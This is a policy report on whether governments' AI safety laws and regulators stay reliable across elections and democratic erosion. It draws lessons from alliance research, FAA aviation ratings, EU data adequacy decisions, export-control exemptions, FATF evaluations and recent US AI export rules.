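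Alliances were more likely to end early after a member's political institutions changed. Leeds and Savun counted a change when a country had moved at least two points in either direction on an 11-point scale of democracy or autocracy since it signed. This measures a change in how a country makes policy, so an ordinary handover from one elected party to another would not count. Changes in military power, new alliances and a reduced outside threat also made an early end more likely.

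The same study found that democracies seemed less likely to break their alliances. The evidence is limited, because only 7% of the alliances were between two democracies, although another 29% included only one.

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) tested the effect of new leaders more directly in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*. They examined two-country alliances between 1919 and 2001 and identified leaders whose support came from different groups in society than their predecessors' had. The arrival of such a leader was associated with abandoning alliances before their scheduled end in non-democracies, but had no effect on the chance of this in democracies.

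This is good evidence against a simple version of the objection, but a finding of no effect cannot rule out a very small effect. If each change of party added one percentage point to the risk, a study might easily miss it, yet the extra risk over five changes would be almost five points.

*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) extended the comparison beyond alliances. When a new leader had different supporters from the previous one, democracies kept more consistent policies than other countries on alliances, UN General Assembly votes and economic sanctions. On trade, both democracies and other countries were more likely to change policy after such a leader took office.

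Democracies had no clear advantage in trade, and this is probably the most relevant of the four results for a supplier interested in safety regulation. Tariffs and safety rules both impose costs on particular domestic companies, which gives those companies a reason to lobby a new government. Few companies have as much at stake in how their country votes at the UN.

Researchers also dispute what the alliance studies measure. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) object to treating long-lasting alliances as proof that democracies are reliable. They argue that democracies may sign formal alliances because their informal promises are less believable. An alliance can also last for decades without any member needing help, so its length does not show whether its members would fight.

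Leeds and Savun's data support part of this warning. Alliances that ended because they had fulfilled their purpose had the shortest average life, so a short alliance was often a successful one. But Leeds and Savun counted broken promises separately from other endings, which answers the simplest form of the criticism. The same caution applies to a safety law, which may survive several elections because no government has ever had to enforce it against anyone important.

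### Whether elections make a country less dependable

Policy can also change in countries without competitive elections. The realistic alternative to a democracy is often an autocracy, whose ruler can change policy without a bill, a vote or any notice. In October 2022, Xi Jinping defended China's strict zero-COVID policy at the Communist Party congress. He and the party were still in power when the government dropped most of it on 7 December, after protests and with the economy suffering.

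Policy changes are often easier to foresee in a democracy than in an autocracy. Elections usually have a known date or deadline, and opposition parties often publish what they intend to repeal. Journalists and courts may also expose a government that has stopped applying its own law. Some autocracies keep the same policies for decades, which a supplier might prefer to a new government every four years, but outsiders may learn that a rule has lapsed only after something has gone wrong.

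Elections alone are therefore a poor reason to trust a country less or to treat it as a temporary partner. They can still endanger a particular law, especially if it imposes high costs on business and one major party has promised to repeal it, so the law and the parties' positions are worth examining.

### A new party or weaker institutions

An ordinary change of governing party leaves the courts, elections and press in place. The new government may weaken a safety law, but opponents can challenge any unlawful step in court, reporters can describe the result, and voters can reverse it. Democratic erosion, in which a government weakens these checks on itself, is more serious for a supplier because the same checks also help deter violations of the law.

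Erosion can begin with a fair election. Hungary's Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010 and used it to rewrite the constitution. It then lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced many senior judges out at once. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in November 2012 that this broke EU law, but by then other people had filled many of the posts. Hungary remained in the EU throughout, so counting treaty exits would miss this erosion.

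*Democracy Report 2025*, from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which rates democracy around the world, counted 45 countries moving towards autocracy at the end of 2024, about a quarter of those it covered. Of these, 27 had been democracies when the decline began, and only nine still were. This suggests that a supplier should not expect a decline to stop by itself. Because the figures count only countries already in decline, they don't show how likely a healthy democracy is to start declining.

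Democratic erosion may leave a safety law's text unchanged. A government that controls the courts and the regulator can apply the law to its critics and excuse its friends or its own agencies. A supplier should therefore worry more when a government removes judges, postpones an election or closes independent news outlets than when the party that passed the law loses an ordinary election.

### Applying the evidence to new technical rules

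Treaties and alliances are imperfect guides to how long AI regulation will last. Governments generally join treaties that they expect to keep, and some treaties require little of them. A safety law can impose immediate costs on companies that never agreed to it. A government can also repeal such a law without notifying foreign partners, unless a treaty or access agreement requires notice.

New rules may also have fewer defenders. After ten years, a regulator has experienced staff, and companies that have paid to comply may object if newcomers are exempted. A new law has neither, although none of these studies tests how much that matters for AI.

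A technical rule must also change to remain useful. For example, a computation threshold needs to be lowered as training becomes more efficient. The veto players who protect the law from repeal may also block that amendment. A regulator that can adjust the threshold on its own can keep the law up to date, but a new government might press it to raise the threshold until the law covers nobody.

One compromise is to put the law's purpose, main duties and enforcement powers in statute and let the regulator update the technical details. The law can require the regulator to explain each change publicly and allow courts to review the changes. This lets the rules keep up with the technology, at some risk that the regulator will weaken them.

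The explanations in these studies apply to AI laws better than the numbers do. Helfer counted only formal exits, while Leeds and Savun also counted broken promises and found that members had broken about a third of the alliances. The studies cover different kinds of agreement, so the gap between their figures does not measure hidden cheating. But it is a good reason not to treat Helfer's figure of one exit for every 21 ratifications as the chance that a government will abandon an AI law.

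### Signs of durability that outsiders can check

A supplier can look for six features that should make a safety law harder to reverse. One is judicial review, the power of courts to decide whether the government has acted lawfully.

| Feature | Why it helps | What an outsider can check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute instead of decree | Repeal needs a vote in the legislature | Official text, and which details ministers can change alone | A large majority may repeal it quickly |
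| Several veto players | Any of them can block a repeal | Constitution, seats held by each party, election dates | Players who all dislike the law will not protect it |
| Cross-party support | A new government has less to gain from repeal | Recorded votes and current manifestos | Parties can change their minds together |
| Independent regulator | Ministers cannot easily halt enforcement | Rules on appointment, dismissal and budgets, and past decisions | Officials may still defer to ministers |
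| Judicial review | Courts can stop unlawful shortcuts | Past rulings against the government, and whether it obeyed | Courts usually cannot save a law that parliament repeals properly |
| Treaty obligation | Leaving takes time and damages relations with other members | Duties, notice period and list of members | A government can remain a member and ignore its duties |

The studies give no weights for these features, so adding them up into a score out of six would be false precision. Some features also depend on others. A regulator's legal independence does little if no court will enforce it, and a treaty may not restrain a government if nobody can report its breaches. A supplier should therefore check the courts, elections and press first. If those are failing, a country with all six features on paper could still be risky to supply.

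## How aviation, data protection and export control judge other countries' rules

Governments have judged each other's rules for decades in aviation, data protection and export control. Often one government issues an equivalence decision, a finding that another country's rules are comparable to its own, and grants that country a privilege such as receiving data about the first government's citizens. Aviation regulators instead measure every country against an international standard. Some countries that passed these assessments later stopped meeting the requirements, and there is a record of how the judging governments responded.

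### Aviation ratings

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated other countries' aviation regulators since 1992. A foreign airline that wants to fly to the US, or to carry an American airline's flight code on its own flights (code-sharing), needs its home regulator to pass. The FAA checks whether the regulator meets the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, and does not require it to copy American rules.

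According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, assessors check eight elements. Two cover a country's aviation law and its detailed regulations. The other six cover the regulator's work, such as whether it has qualified staff, inspects airlines and gets safety problems fixed. A small team, including inspectors and a lawyer, usually spends a week in the country with a standard checklist. A country that meets the standard on all eight is rated Category 1, and one that fails any is rated Category 2.

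A good statute alone is therefore not enough. In the programme's first assessments, two-thirds of the regulators did not meet their obligations under the international aviation treaty.

Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the US, under closer inspection, but they cannot add any, and airlines that do not yet fly to the US cannot start. The FAA has no fixed timetable for repeating its assessments and can reassess a country whenever it suspects a problem.

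Mexico has lost the FAA's Category 1 air safety rating twice, in 2010 and on 25 May 2021. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021) says a four-month reassessment found that Mexico fell below ICAO's minimum safety standards in several areas. The FAA announced the downgrade over the Mexican government's objections, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. downgrades Mexico air safety rating, offers assistance*.

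The government of President Andrés Manuel López Obrador (AMLO) promised to recover the Category 1 rating within four months, Mexico News Daily's *AMLO* reported, but it took almost 28 months. An American review in 2022 found that Mexico had fixed the original problems, but raised concerns about legislation, money and hiring. American experts visited several times to help, and the FAA restored the rating on 14 September 2023. López Obrador was president throughout, so a change of government doesn't explain the downgrade or the recovery.

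The improvement may not have lasted. A news article from August 2026, reprinted in JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *MEXICO's FAA is in trouble again* (2026), reports that the regulator's funding has fallen by 37% since the restoration, despite Mexico's promise to increase it. The FAA assessed the regulator again that month. By Mexico's own account, in La Crónica de Hoy's *México mantiene la Categoría 1 en seguridad aérea* (2026), the assessors made 21 observations on a list of 339 items, some about inspections, training and staffing. Mexico has kept Category 1 for now. The FAA is due to visit again in December, and a new result is due in February 2027. A supplier that read only Mexico's aviation statutes would have missed the budget cut.

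A country's aviation safety rating can lag behind events, as India's did. ICAO raised two serious concerns about the Indian regulator in December 2012. The FAA audited the regulator in September 2013 and downgraded it in January 2014, thirteen months after ICAO raised its concerns and five months after ICAO accepted that India had resolved them, according to ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight* says the main finding was a shortage of flight operations inspectors. India regained Category 1 in April 2015.

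The FAA next audited India in October 2021 and took about 18 months to announce that India had passed. Another audit ended on 20 November 2026, the year after an Air India crash killed 260 people. A supplier might reasonably want an answer sooner after a crash, even though a crash does not prove that the regulator failed.

Suspicions of political favour are common, but there is little proof. López Obrador called the restoration of Mexico's rating "a sign that relations are very good", and JDA, a consultancy, thinks the US government helped both Mexico and India. Friendship does not seem to be decisive, since the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists China in Category 1 and six small Caribbean states, which share a regulator, in Category 2.

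The US also has a commercial reason to be strict, since American airlines benefit when Mexican competitors cannot add routes. In October 2025 the US transportation secretary blocked 13 routes to Mexico in a dispute over airport access. He used other powers and did not change the safety rating, which helped keep the rating credible.

In *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024), a notice of proposed changes, the FAA said its ratings are not reliable unless it stays in regular contact with the foreign regulator. It proposed dropping inactive countries from the list after two years instead of four. It also proposed adding an asterisk to a country's Category 1 rating as soon as it told the country that a reassessment was coming, so that travellers would know the rating was in doubt before the reassessment was finished.

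### EU data protection decisions

Companies can send personal data out of the EU most easily when the destination country has an adequacy decision. This is the European Commission's finding that the country's protection of personal data is, in the Court of Justice's words, "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The Commission looks at the country's privacy law, regulator and courts, and at how police and intelligence agencies can obtain data. The EU's national data regulators then give an opinion, and the member states vote.

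Including intelligence agencies matters for AI access because most AI laws exempt national security. EU law also requires the Commission to monitor each country continuously and review its decision on that country at least every four years. The Commission can suspend or repeal a decision if protection declines.

The Commission has been reluctant to do so with the US. In 2000 it approved Safe Harbour, under which American companies promised to follow privacy principles. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance. The European Parliament called for the suspension of Safe Harbour in March 2014, but the Commission chose to negotiate improvements. Safe Harbour remained in force until October 2015, when the Court of Justice struck it down in a case that began with a complaint by Max Schrems, an Austrian law student.

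Its replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted from July 2016 to July 2020. In 2018 Parliament called for its suspension too, and the Commission again kept it. The Court then ruled that American surveillance went further than strictly necessary and that Europeans had no independent body to complain to. The ruling ended the arrangement for more than 5,000 companies immediately, without a grace period. They could still send data under standard contracts that bind the recipient, but in 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring data to the US this way.

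The present arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. It depends on an executive order by President Biden that limits surveillance and sets up a court to review complaints from Europeans. A later president could revoke the order. The framework also relies on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American agency, to check whether the intelligence services follow the order.

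The Trump administration removed the board's three Democratic members within days of taking office in January 2025. That left one member, too few for the board to make formal decisions. A federal judge ruled in May that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. Biden's order stayed in force, and the Commission kept the framework.

In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, who then appealed. The Court judged the Commission's decision by the facts of July 2023, when the oversight board still had its members. This is normal in law, but it means that a court can uphold a finding about a country after the government it was based on has left office. The Court also noted that the Commission must keep monitoring the US and can suspend the framework if conditions change. This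 leaves the Commission, which had twice been slow to act, responsible for responding to later changes.

### The British sunset clause

The Commission treated the UK differently. In June 2021, after the UK had left the EU, the Commission adopted two adequacy decisions for it, one for general data and one for police data. Both had a sunset clause, meaning they would expire on 27 June 2025 unless renewed.

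By then the UK had changed both its government and its data law. A Conservative bill to loosen the law had lapsed when the 2024 election was called, and Labour passed its own version, the Data (Use and Access) Act, in June 2025. The European Commission (2025) gave itself six more months to study the Act, then renewed both decisions until 27 December 2031. According to eucrim's *Commission Renewed Adequacy Decisions for Data Transfers to the UK*, the Commission first considered an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators.

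The clause was useful because it put the burden on the side that wanted the arrangement to continue. The UK's privilege would have expired if the Commission had done nothing, whereas someone had to win a court case to end the US's. The deadline also happened to fall just as the law was changing, so the Commission had to review the new rules.

But a deadline doesn't guarantee a strict review, because a privilege is harder to let expire when more people depend on it. Companies on both sides had built their business around free transfers, and letting the decisions lapse would have disrupted them all at once. A University of East Anglia commentary interprets the renewal as a judgement that continuity and trust mattered more than short-term differences in regulation.

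Lewis Silkin's *EU Santa delivers expected but still welcome gift of adequacy this Christmas* (2025) points out that only the British decisions have an expiry date. Yet the UK had inherited the EU's own data law, while the EU's top court had twice struck down adequacy decisions for the US. The Commission feared that the UK would drift away from EU rules after Brexit, which is a fair reason to include an expiry date but doesn't justify leaving one out of the American decision. The importance of American technology companies to Europe's economy is probably part of why the Commission left it out.

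The Commission has also been slow with less prominent countries. It was supposed to review eleven old decisions, on countries such as Switzerland, Argentina and Israel, by May 2020. It published the review in January 2024 and kept all eleven.

### Export control exemptions

The US normally requires a licence to export military goods and technology. Since 1 September 2024, approved organisations in Australia and the UK have been able to receive many of these exports without a licence. The exemption depends on findings that the country's export controls are comparable to American ones and that it has given American organisations a similar exemption. The State Department certified both findings to Congress on 15 August 2024, according to Perkins Coie's *Export control exemptions facilitate US defense and sensitive technology trade*. Technologies on an excluded list still need a licence.

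Australia had to change its law to qualify. In 2024 its parliament made it a crime to pass controlled technology to many foreign citizens, even inside Australia. Universities complained that this would hinder research, and the law is better evidence of the government's commitment because it passed despite their opposition. The State Department did not certify the two countries at its first opportunity, in April 2024, because their new rules were not ready.

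Still, politics came before the comparison of rules. Congress named Australia and the UK, America's partners in the AUKUS defence pact, in the law that created the exemption. A country with better export controls but no such pact could not have applied. The State Department (2024) also published a draft of the exemption on 1 May, more than three months before it found that the two countries qualified. There was little doubt that they would get the exemption, and the test determined when and on what terms.

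The exemption for Australia and the UK is too new to show what happens when a country's export controls fail, but an older one for Canada gives a better idea. In April 1999 the State Department cut it back sharply after American military goods had passed through Canada to countries barred from receiving them. Canada tightened its law and set up a programme to register and screen everyone who handled controlled goods, and the US restored much of the exemption in 2001. The two countries remained close allies throughout, and the same party governed Canada.

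A second American scheme ties a country's privileges more closely to its own rules. In September 2024 the Commerce Department placed export controls on some quantum computers, chip-making equipment and other advanced technologies, and created a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Japan and the UK were among the first to benefit. The department judges each technology separately, so a country can qualify for quantum computers but not for chip-making equipment.

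This arrangement is sensible because a country that controls quantum computers well has shown little about how it handles anything else. It also lets the department remove only the affected item from a country's list if the country drops one control. But the department has discretion over this, and a country that loses an item has no independent body to appeal to.

### Police requests for data and the dispute over Apple

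American law generally stops companies such as Google from giving the contents of users' messages directly to foreign police. The police have to ask the US government for help, which can take many months. The CLOUD Act, passed in 2018, lets the US sign agreements that allow a partner country's police to request data directly from the companies when investigating serious crimes.

To qualify, a country must protect privacy and civil liberties well, both in its law and in how it applies that law. The attorney general makes this finding, and the secretary of state must concur. Congress then has 180 days to object, and the attorney general must repeat the finding every five years. The US can also refuse to let a partner use the agreement for a particular order, without ending the whole agreement.

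The UK's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. The UK sent American companies more than 20,000 requests in the first two years under its agreement, nearly all for interception. In November 2024 the US Justice Department told Congress that the UK still qualified.

About two months later, the British government secretly ordered Apple to make it possible to read encrypted backups that Apple could not open. The order reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple responded in February 2025 by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from the UK. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told members of Congress that access to Americans' encrypted data would seriously violate their privacy, and said her lawyers were checking whether the order broke the CLOUD Act agreement.

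The agreement stayed in force throughout the dispute. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that the UK had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the British government had issued a new order, this time only for British users' data.

A Labour government issued the order under the Investigatory Powers Act, which a Conservative government had passed just over eight years earlier, in 2016. The UK had not weakened any rule. The Act was already law when the Americans certified the UK. They correctly judged that the UK was a democracy with courts and legal safeguards, but they could not tell from that how a minister would use a lawful power against an American company. A supplier of advanced models faces the same problem with any government that has broad intelligence powers, even if that government never repeals a rule.

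The dispute also raises doubts about the certification. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that the Justice Department had played down the coming British demand to Congress. If so, officials may have chosen to protect a useful partnership. American objections also helped change the order's scope, which suggests that an agreement gives a government influence over its partner even if it cannot predict its partner's actions.

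### Rating law and practice separately

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) rates each country's work against money laundering in two ways. Its technical compliance ratings cover whether the country has the laws and institutions required by FATF's 40 recommendations. Its effectiveness ratings cover whether those laws and institutions achieve eleven practical results, such as prosecuting money launderers and confiscating their money. Reviewers from other governments visit the country and look at its cases and statistics.

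The two ratings can be far apart. In a 2022 survey of its own evaluations, FATF found that 52% of countries had the laws needed to identify the real owners of companies, but only 9% were achieving the intended result. A supplier that judged countries only by whether they had these laws would have overestimated most of those that did.

In South Africa, for example, a report in October 2021 found serious gaps in the law and rated effectiveness low or moderate on all eleven results. The reviewers blamed much of this on "state capture", the years in which businesspeople and politicians around President Jacob Zuma had weakened the police, prosecutors and tax authority. South Africa passed two laws in December 2022 to fix the legal gaps. FATF still put it on the grey list of countries under closer monitoring in February 2023, because the new laws had not yet led to enough investigations and prosecutions.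 FATF removed South Africa from the list in October 2025, after the country had worked through an agreed plan.

FATF was also very late. Its previous evaluation of South Africa came out in February 2009, three months before Zuma took office, and it did not publish the next one until after he resigned in February 2018. FATF has since moved to a cycle of about six years, which is still longer than most governments last.

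Politics also affects FATF's listings, because member governments decide together which countries to list. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022. In 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of his party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list. He may have been exaggerating for a friendly audience, and Pakistan did have real failings to correct, but his remark gave Pakistan's government grounds to call the listing political.

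### The systems compared

| System | Test | Who decides | How often | If a country slips | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation ratings | ICAO standards, in law and practice | FAA | No fixed interval | Existing flights continue but airlines cannot add any | Mexico, downgraded 2021, restored 2023 |
| EU adequacy decisions | Protection essentially equivalent to the EU's | Commission, subject to the EU courts | At least every four years; British decisions also expire | Commission can suspend; courts can end the decision at once | US arrangements, struck down 2015 and 2020 |
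| US defence trade exemptions | For Australia and the UK, comparable controls and a similar exemption for the US | State Department | Certified in 2024; terms revised in 2025 | Department can narrow the exemption | Canada's older exemption, cut 1999, largely restored 2001 |
| US licence exception | Equivalent control on the same technology | Commerce Department | As countries change their controls | Department can remove one item or country | Quantum computers, from 2024 |
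| CLOUD Act agreements | Good protection of privacy and rights, in law and practice | Attorney general and secretary of state; Congress can object | Every five years | US can refuse particular orders or end the agreement | British order to Apple, 2025 |
| FATF evaluations | 40 recommendations and 11 practical results | Member governments | About every six years | Grey list, with an agreed plan | South Africa, listed 2023, removed 2025 |

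Changes of governing party had little to do with the downgrades in the table. Mexico, Canada and South Africa were each downgraded and later restored under a single governing party. The American surveillance that led to the end of Safe Harbour had continued under presidents of both parties. The clearest case of a new government weakening the basis for a privilege is the removal of the American oversight board's members in 2025, and it led to no downgrade.

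These are well-known examples, not a random sample, so they can't be used to measure how often elections matter. They do suggest that the judging government is also a weak point, because it may notice a problem late, or notice it in time but find that acting would be too expensive.

### What AI access could borrow

Repeated review is the easiest feature to copy, but a supplier could miss changes between reviews. If a government is equally likely to weaken its rules at any time, a supplier that reviews them every four years will take two years on average to find out, and one that reviews them every six years will take three. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven months of 2026, so a country could receive several generations of models before the supplier reviewed its rules again. A supplier would need both scheduled reviews and the power to reassess a country at any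 time, as the FAA can.

A similar assessment for AI would also need regular contact between reviews. The FAA learns about a foreign regulator by working with it on everyday matters, and says its ratings become unreliable without that contact. A company that hosts a model can similarly see some of what its customers do, but it loses that view once it hands over the weights.

AI suppliers could also downgrade a country without cutting it off, as aviation regulators do. For example, a hospital could keep the model it already uses while the country waits for the next one. The country would have a reason to improve, and the supplier would be more willing to act than if its only option were to switch everything off. The European Commission's reluctance to suspend the American arrangements shows that a severe penalty can go unused.

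A freeze is suitable when a regulator is short of staff or a law has fallen behind. It would be a poor response to an intelligence service that was already using a model to attack other countries, since the service could keep using the version it had. The FAA has a separate power to restrict flights immediately when it sees an urgent danger, and an AI supplier would need a similar power.

Publishing the criteria makes favouritism and mistakes easier to detect. The FAA puts its checklist online, discusses its findings with the country before making them final, and publishes the rating. Anyone can see that China passes and some friendly countries do not. By contrast, the White House decided in August 2026 to keep its framework for screening AI models secret. If it judged foreign countries the same way, a government that failed would not know what to fix, and a government that passed might have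 done so because of a trade deal.

FATF's separate ratings for law and practice would be particularly useful for AI. The EU would score well on the text of its AI law, but its enforcement record is only a few months old. The UK would score badly on the text but better on practice because of its testing institute. Averaging the two ratings would make the EU and the UK look alike and hide what a supplier most needs to know about each.

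Most of these systems check the organisation as well as the country. An airline from a Category 1 country still needs its own permit, and a British company has to be an approved user to benefit from the defence exemption. An organisation can also sometimes qualify when its country does not. When the EU's top court struck down a decision allowing data transfers to the US, companies could use contracts to keep transferring data, at some legal risk. An AI supplier could similarly accept a hospital in a country that had failed the test, provided the hospital itself met strict conditions.

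### Where AI differs

Aviation has had international standards since the 1940s, and experts largely agree on what a competent inspector should know and how often to check an airline, so the FAA can work through 339 items in a week. AI has no similar standards or agreement, and most of the testing rules in the twenty-jurisdiction study set no pass mark. An organization that rated countries on AI would have to write its own checklist, with less evidence about which items make people safer.

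Aviation failures are also hard to hide. When an airliner crashes, the public knows within hours, and investigators usually publish the cause. Over time, this shows whether a country's safety rating was accurate. A government's misuse of an AI model would be more like secret surveillance, which the Commission failed to deal with until a leak and a lawsuit forced it to. A rating system for AI would therefore probably react as late as the EU did, unless the supplier can itself see how a country uses the model.

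Finally, airlines rely on their permission to fly every day, and the FAA can block a new route before the first flight. With data and weapons, the recipient keeps what it already has. When the Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, its ruling did not bring back the data that American companies had collected over the previous 15 years. Hosted access to a model is closer to permission to fly because the provider can cut it off, while a recipient keeps a copy of the weights just as it keeps data.

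## Alliance, democracy and user vetting as other grounds for access

The main American rules on who can receive AI technology have depended on whether a country is an ally and whether companies there are likely to pass chips on to China, not on whether it has an AI safety law. Other proposals would favour democracies, or would pay less attention to countries and vet each user. Each of these grounds raises the same questions as a safety law: what a supplier can learn from it, who can check it, and whether an election can change it.

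### Country tiers in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, during its last week in office. From 15 May it would have controlled exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries under the rule. A small group of close allies could buy chips with almost no restrictions. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained barred. Every other country faced limits on how many chips it could import.

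A company in a middle-group country could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips a year without a licence. The cap for each country was 50,000 from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the US. Most data centres contain far fewer than 50,000 such chips, so the cap left room for ordinary commercial use in most countries. Officials mainly wanted to keep the largest computing clusters in the US and allied countries.

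The rule also contained the first export control on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. This control covered only the most powerful models with unpublished weights. Companies could send those weights only to organisations based in the allied countries, and only under strict security.

Companies could also qualify by themselves, so access did not depend only on a country's group. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Commerce Department's export control office (BIS), explains that a data centre company from almost any country outside the arms-embargoed group could apply for trusted status. If it met requirements on ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity, it received its own allowance of chips, which did not count towards its host country's cap.

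AI safety law played no visible part in the grouping. Poland and Portugal were in the middle group and Germany and France were among the allies, although the EU's AI Act applies equally to all four. A middle-group government also had no stated way to move up. Carnegie recommended creating one, but without specifying exactly which reforms would qualify, so that American negotiators kept some leverage. That might produce better deals for the US, but a foreign government would not know which law to pass to move up.

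The rule never took full effect because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

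The text stayed in the regulations, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* pointed out at the time. The government formally removed most of it, including the control on model weights, only on 19 November 2026. For 18 months, the regulations therefore contained a rule that the government had promised not to apply. This regulatory reversal in the supplying country followed an election. A middle-group government that had started negotiating for a larger cap in January 2025 would have lost the basis for its talks by May.

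### The June order against foreign users

The export order of 12 June 2026 applied equally to allies and rivals. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because that was simpler than working out which customers were American.

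Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that the industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco could still use Mythos Preview, the version from April, after the order. She also wrote that the order had cut off ENISA, but the agency had only been invited, so the order delayed access that had not yet begun.

Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June. Officials said they were worried about misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the order had also cut off allied governments.

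A country that had relied on its alliance with the US for steady access would not have been protected from the order. The government had some reason to apply it to everyone, because officials had just learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and in an emergency it is quicker to stop all access than to decide which allies to exempt. The order also lasted only 18 days. Allied leaders and AI executives met Trump at a G7 summit during that time, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order there, so there is no public evidence that alliances helped to end it.

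In July the European Commission warned that without its own computing power, models and data, Europe would depend on systems "that others can suddenly switch off" (quoted in Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*). At a Paris summit in early December, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that both the US and China had restricted access to leading technology in the past year (CursDeGuvernare, *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*).

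Receiving countries therefore face a similar problem with elections. They have to decide how much their hospitals and power companies should rely for their defences on a model that a foreign government can withdraw. Some companies have tried to reassure them. Microsoft promised in 2025 to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. This promise offers some protection, but a lawsuit can take much longer than 18 days.

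Countries can also turn to models whose weights are already public. RUSI gives the example of Singapore, whose national AI programme builds on Qwen, a Chinese model. Even if such models are less capable, they look better the more often the US interrupts access.

### Licences for named countries

The rule that formally ended the Diffusion Rule also created new restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand as countries where importing advanced AI chips now requires an American licence. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter files reports, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. Imports to the United Arab Emirates also require licences, except in deals that involve only organisations the US has already approved,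 according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The stated reason was diversion risk, the chance that a buyer will pass chips on to a country that is not allowed to have them. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that Chinese companies had also been renting chips in foreign data centres, which gave them the computing power without smuggling. The new rule therefore requires a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that provides companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country with more than the computing power of roughly 760 H100 chips.

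Exporters have to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to explain, the law treats the exporter as knowing about any forbidden use. This gives data centres a strong reason to vet their customers even where local law does not require it.

The US commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, without a vote in Congress. The list that governs a country's access can therefore change quickly, even if that country's own AI law might take years to repeal.

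The rule covers chips, so it does not directly restrict a Brazilian hospital that uses Mythos over a network. It still shows how quickly the reasons for judging a country can change. The administration objected to "second-tier status" in May 2025 but had created something similar for six countries by November 2026. The midterm elections, held less than two weeks before the announcement, may have hurried the rule along, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of tougher oversight from Congress. However, no new government had taken office.

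### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led partnership on the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries, including the UK, Japan, Singapore and Israel, founded it in December 2025, and by August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. The EU joined in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 25 June 2026), while the order against foreign users was still in force. Signing brought no quick exemption, since ENISA did not get Mythos 5 until September.

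On 15 November 2026 the US and nine partners signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that they promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. They also plan a joint list of technologies that need more protection, according to Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*.

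Singapore and the UAE were among the nine. The next day, the US released the chip rule that required licences for both countries. Israel had signed too, and the same rule made it harder for Israeli chip designers to have advanced chips manufactured, unless the US had already approved them. Membership clearly did not certify that a country was a safe destination. The two decisions are not quite contradictory, though, since a government can be a sincere partner even if smugglers use its ports.

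Pax Silica is also a weaker commitment than a treaty. Bean acknowledges in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and inconsistent in its membership, because it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. Bean still thinks it is the best group available for the job.

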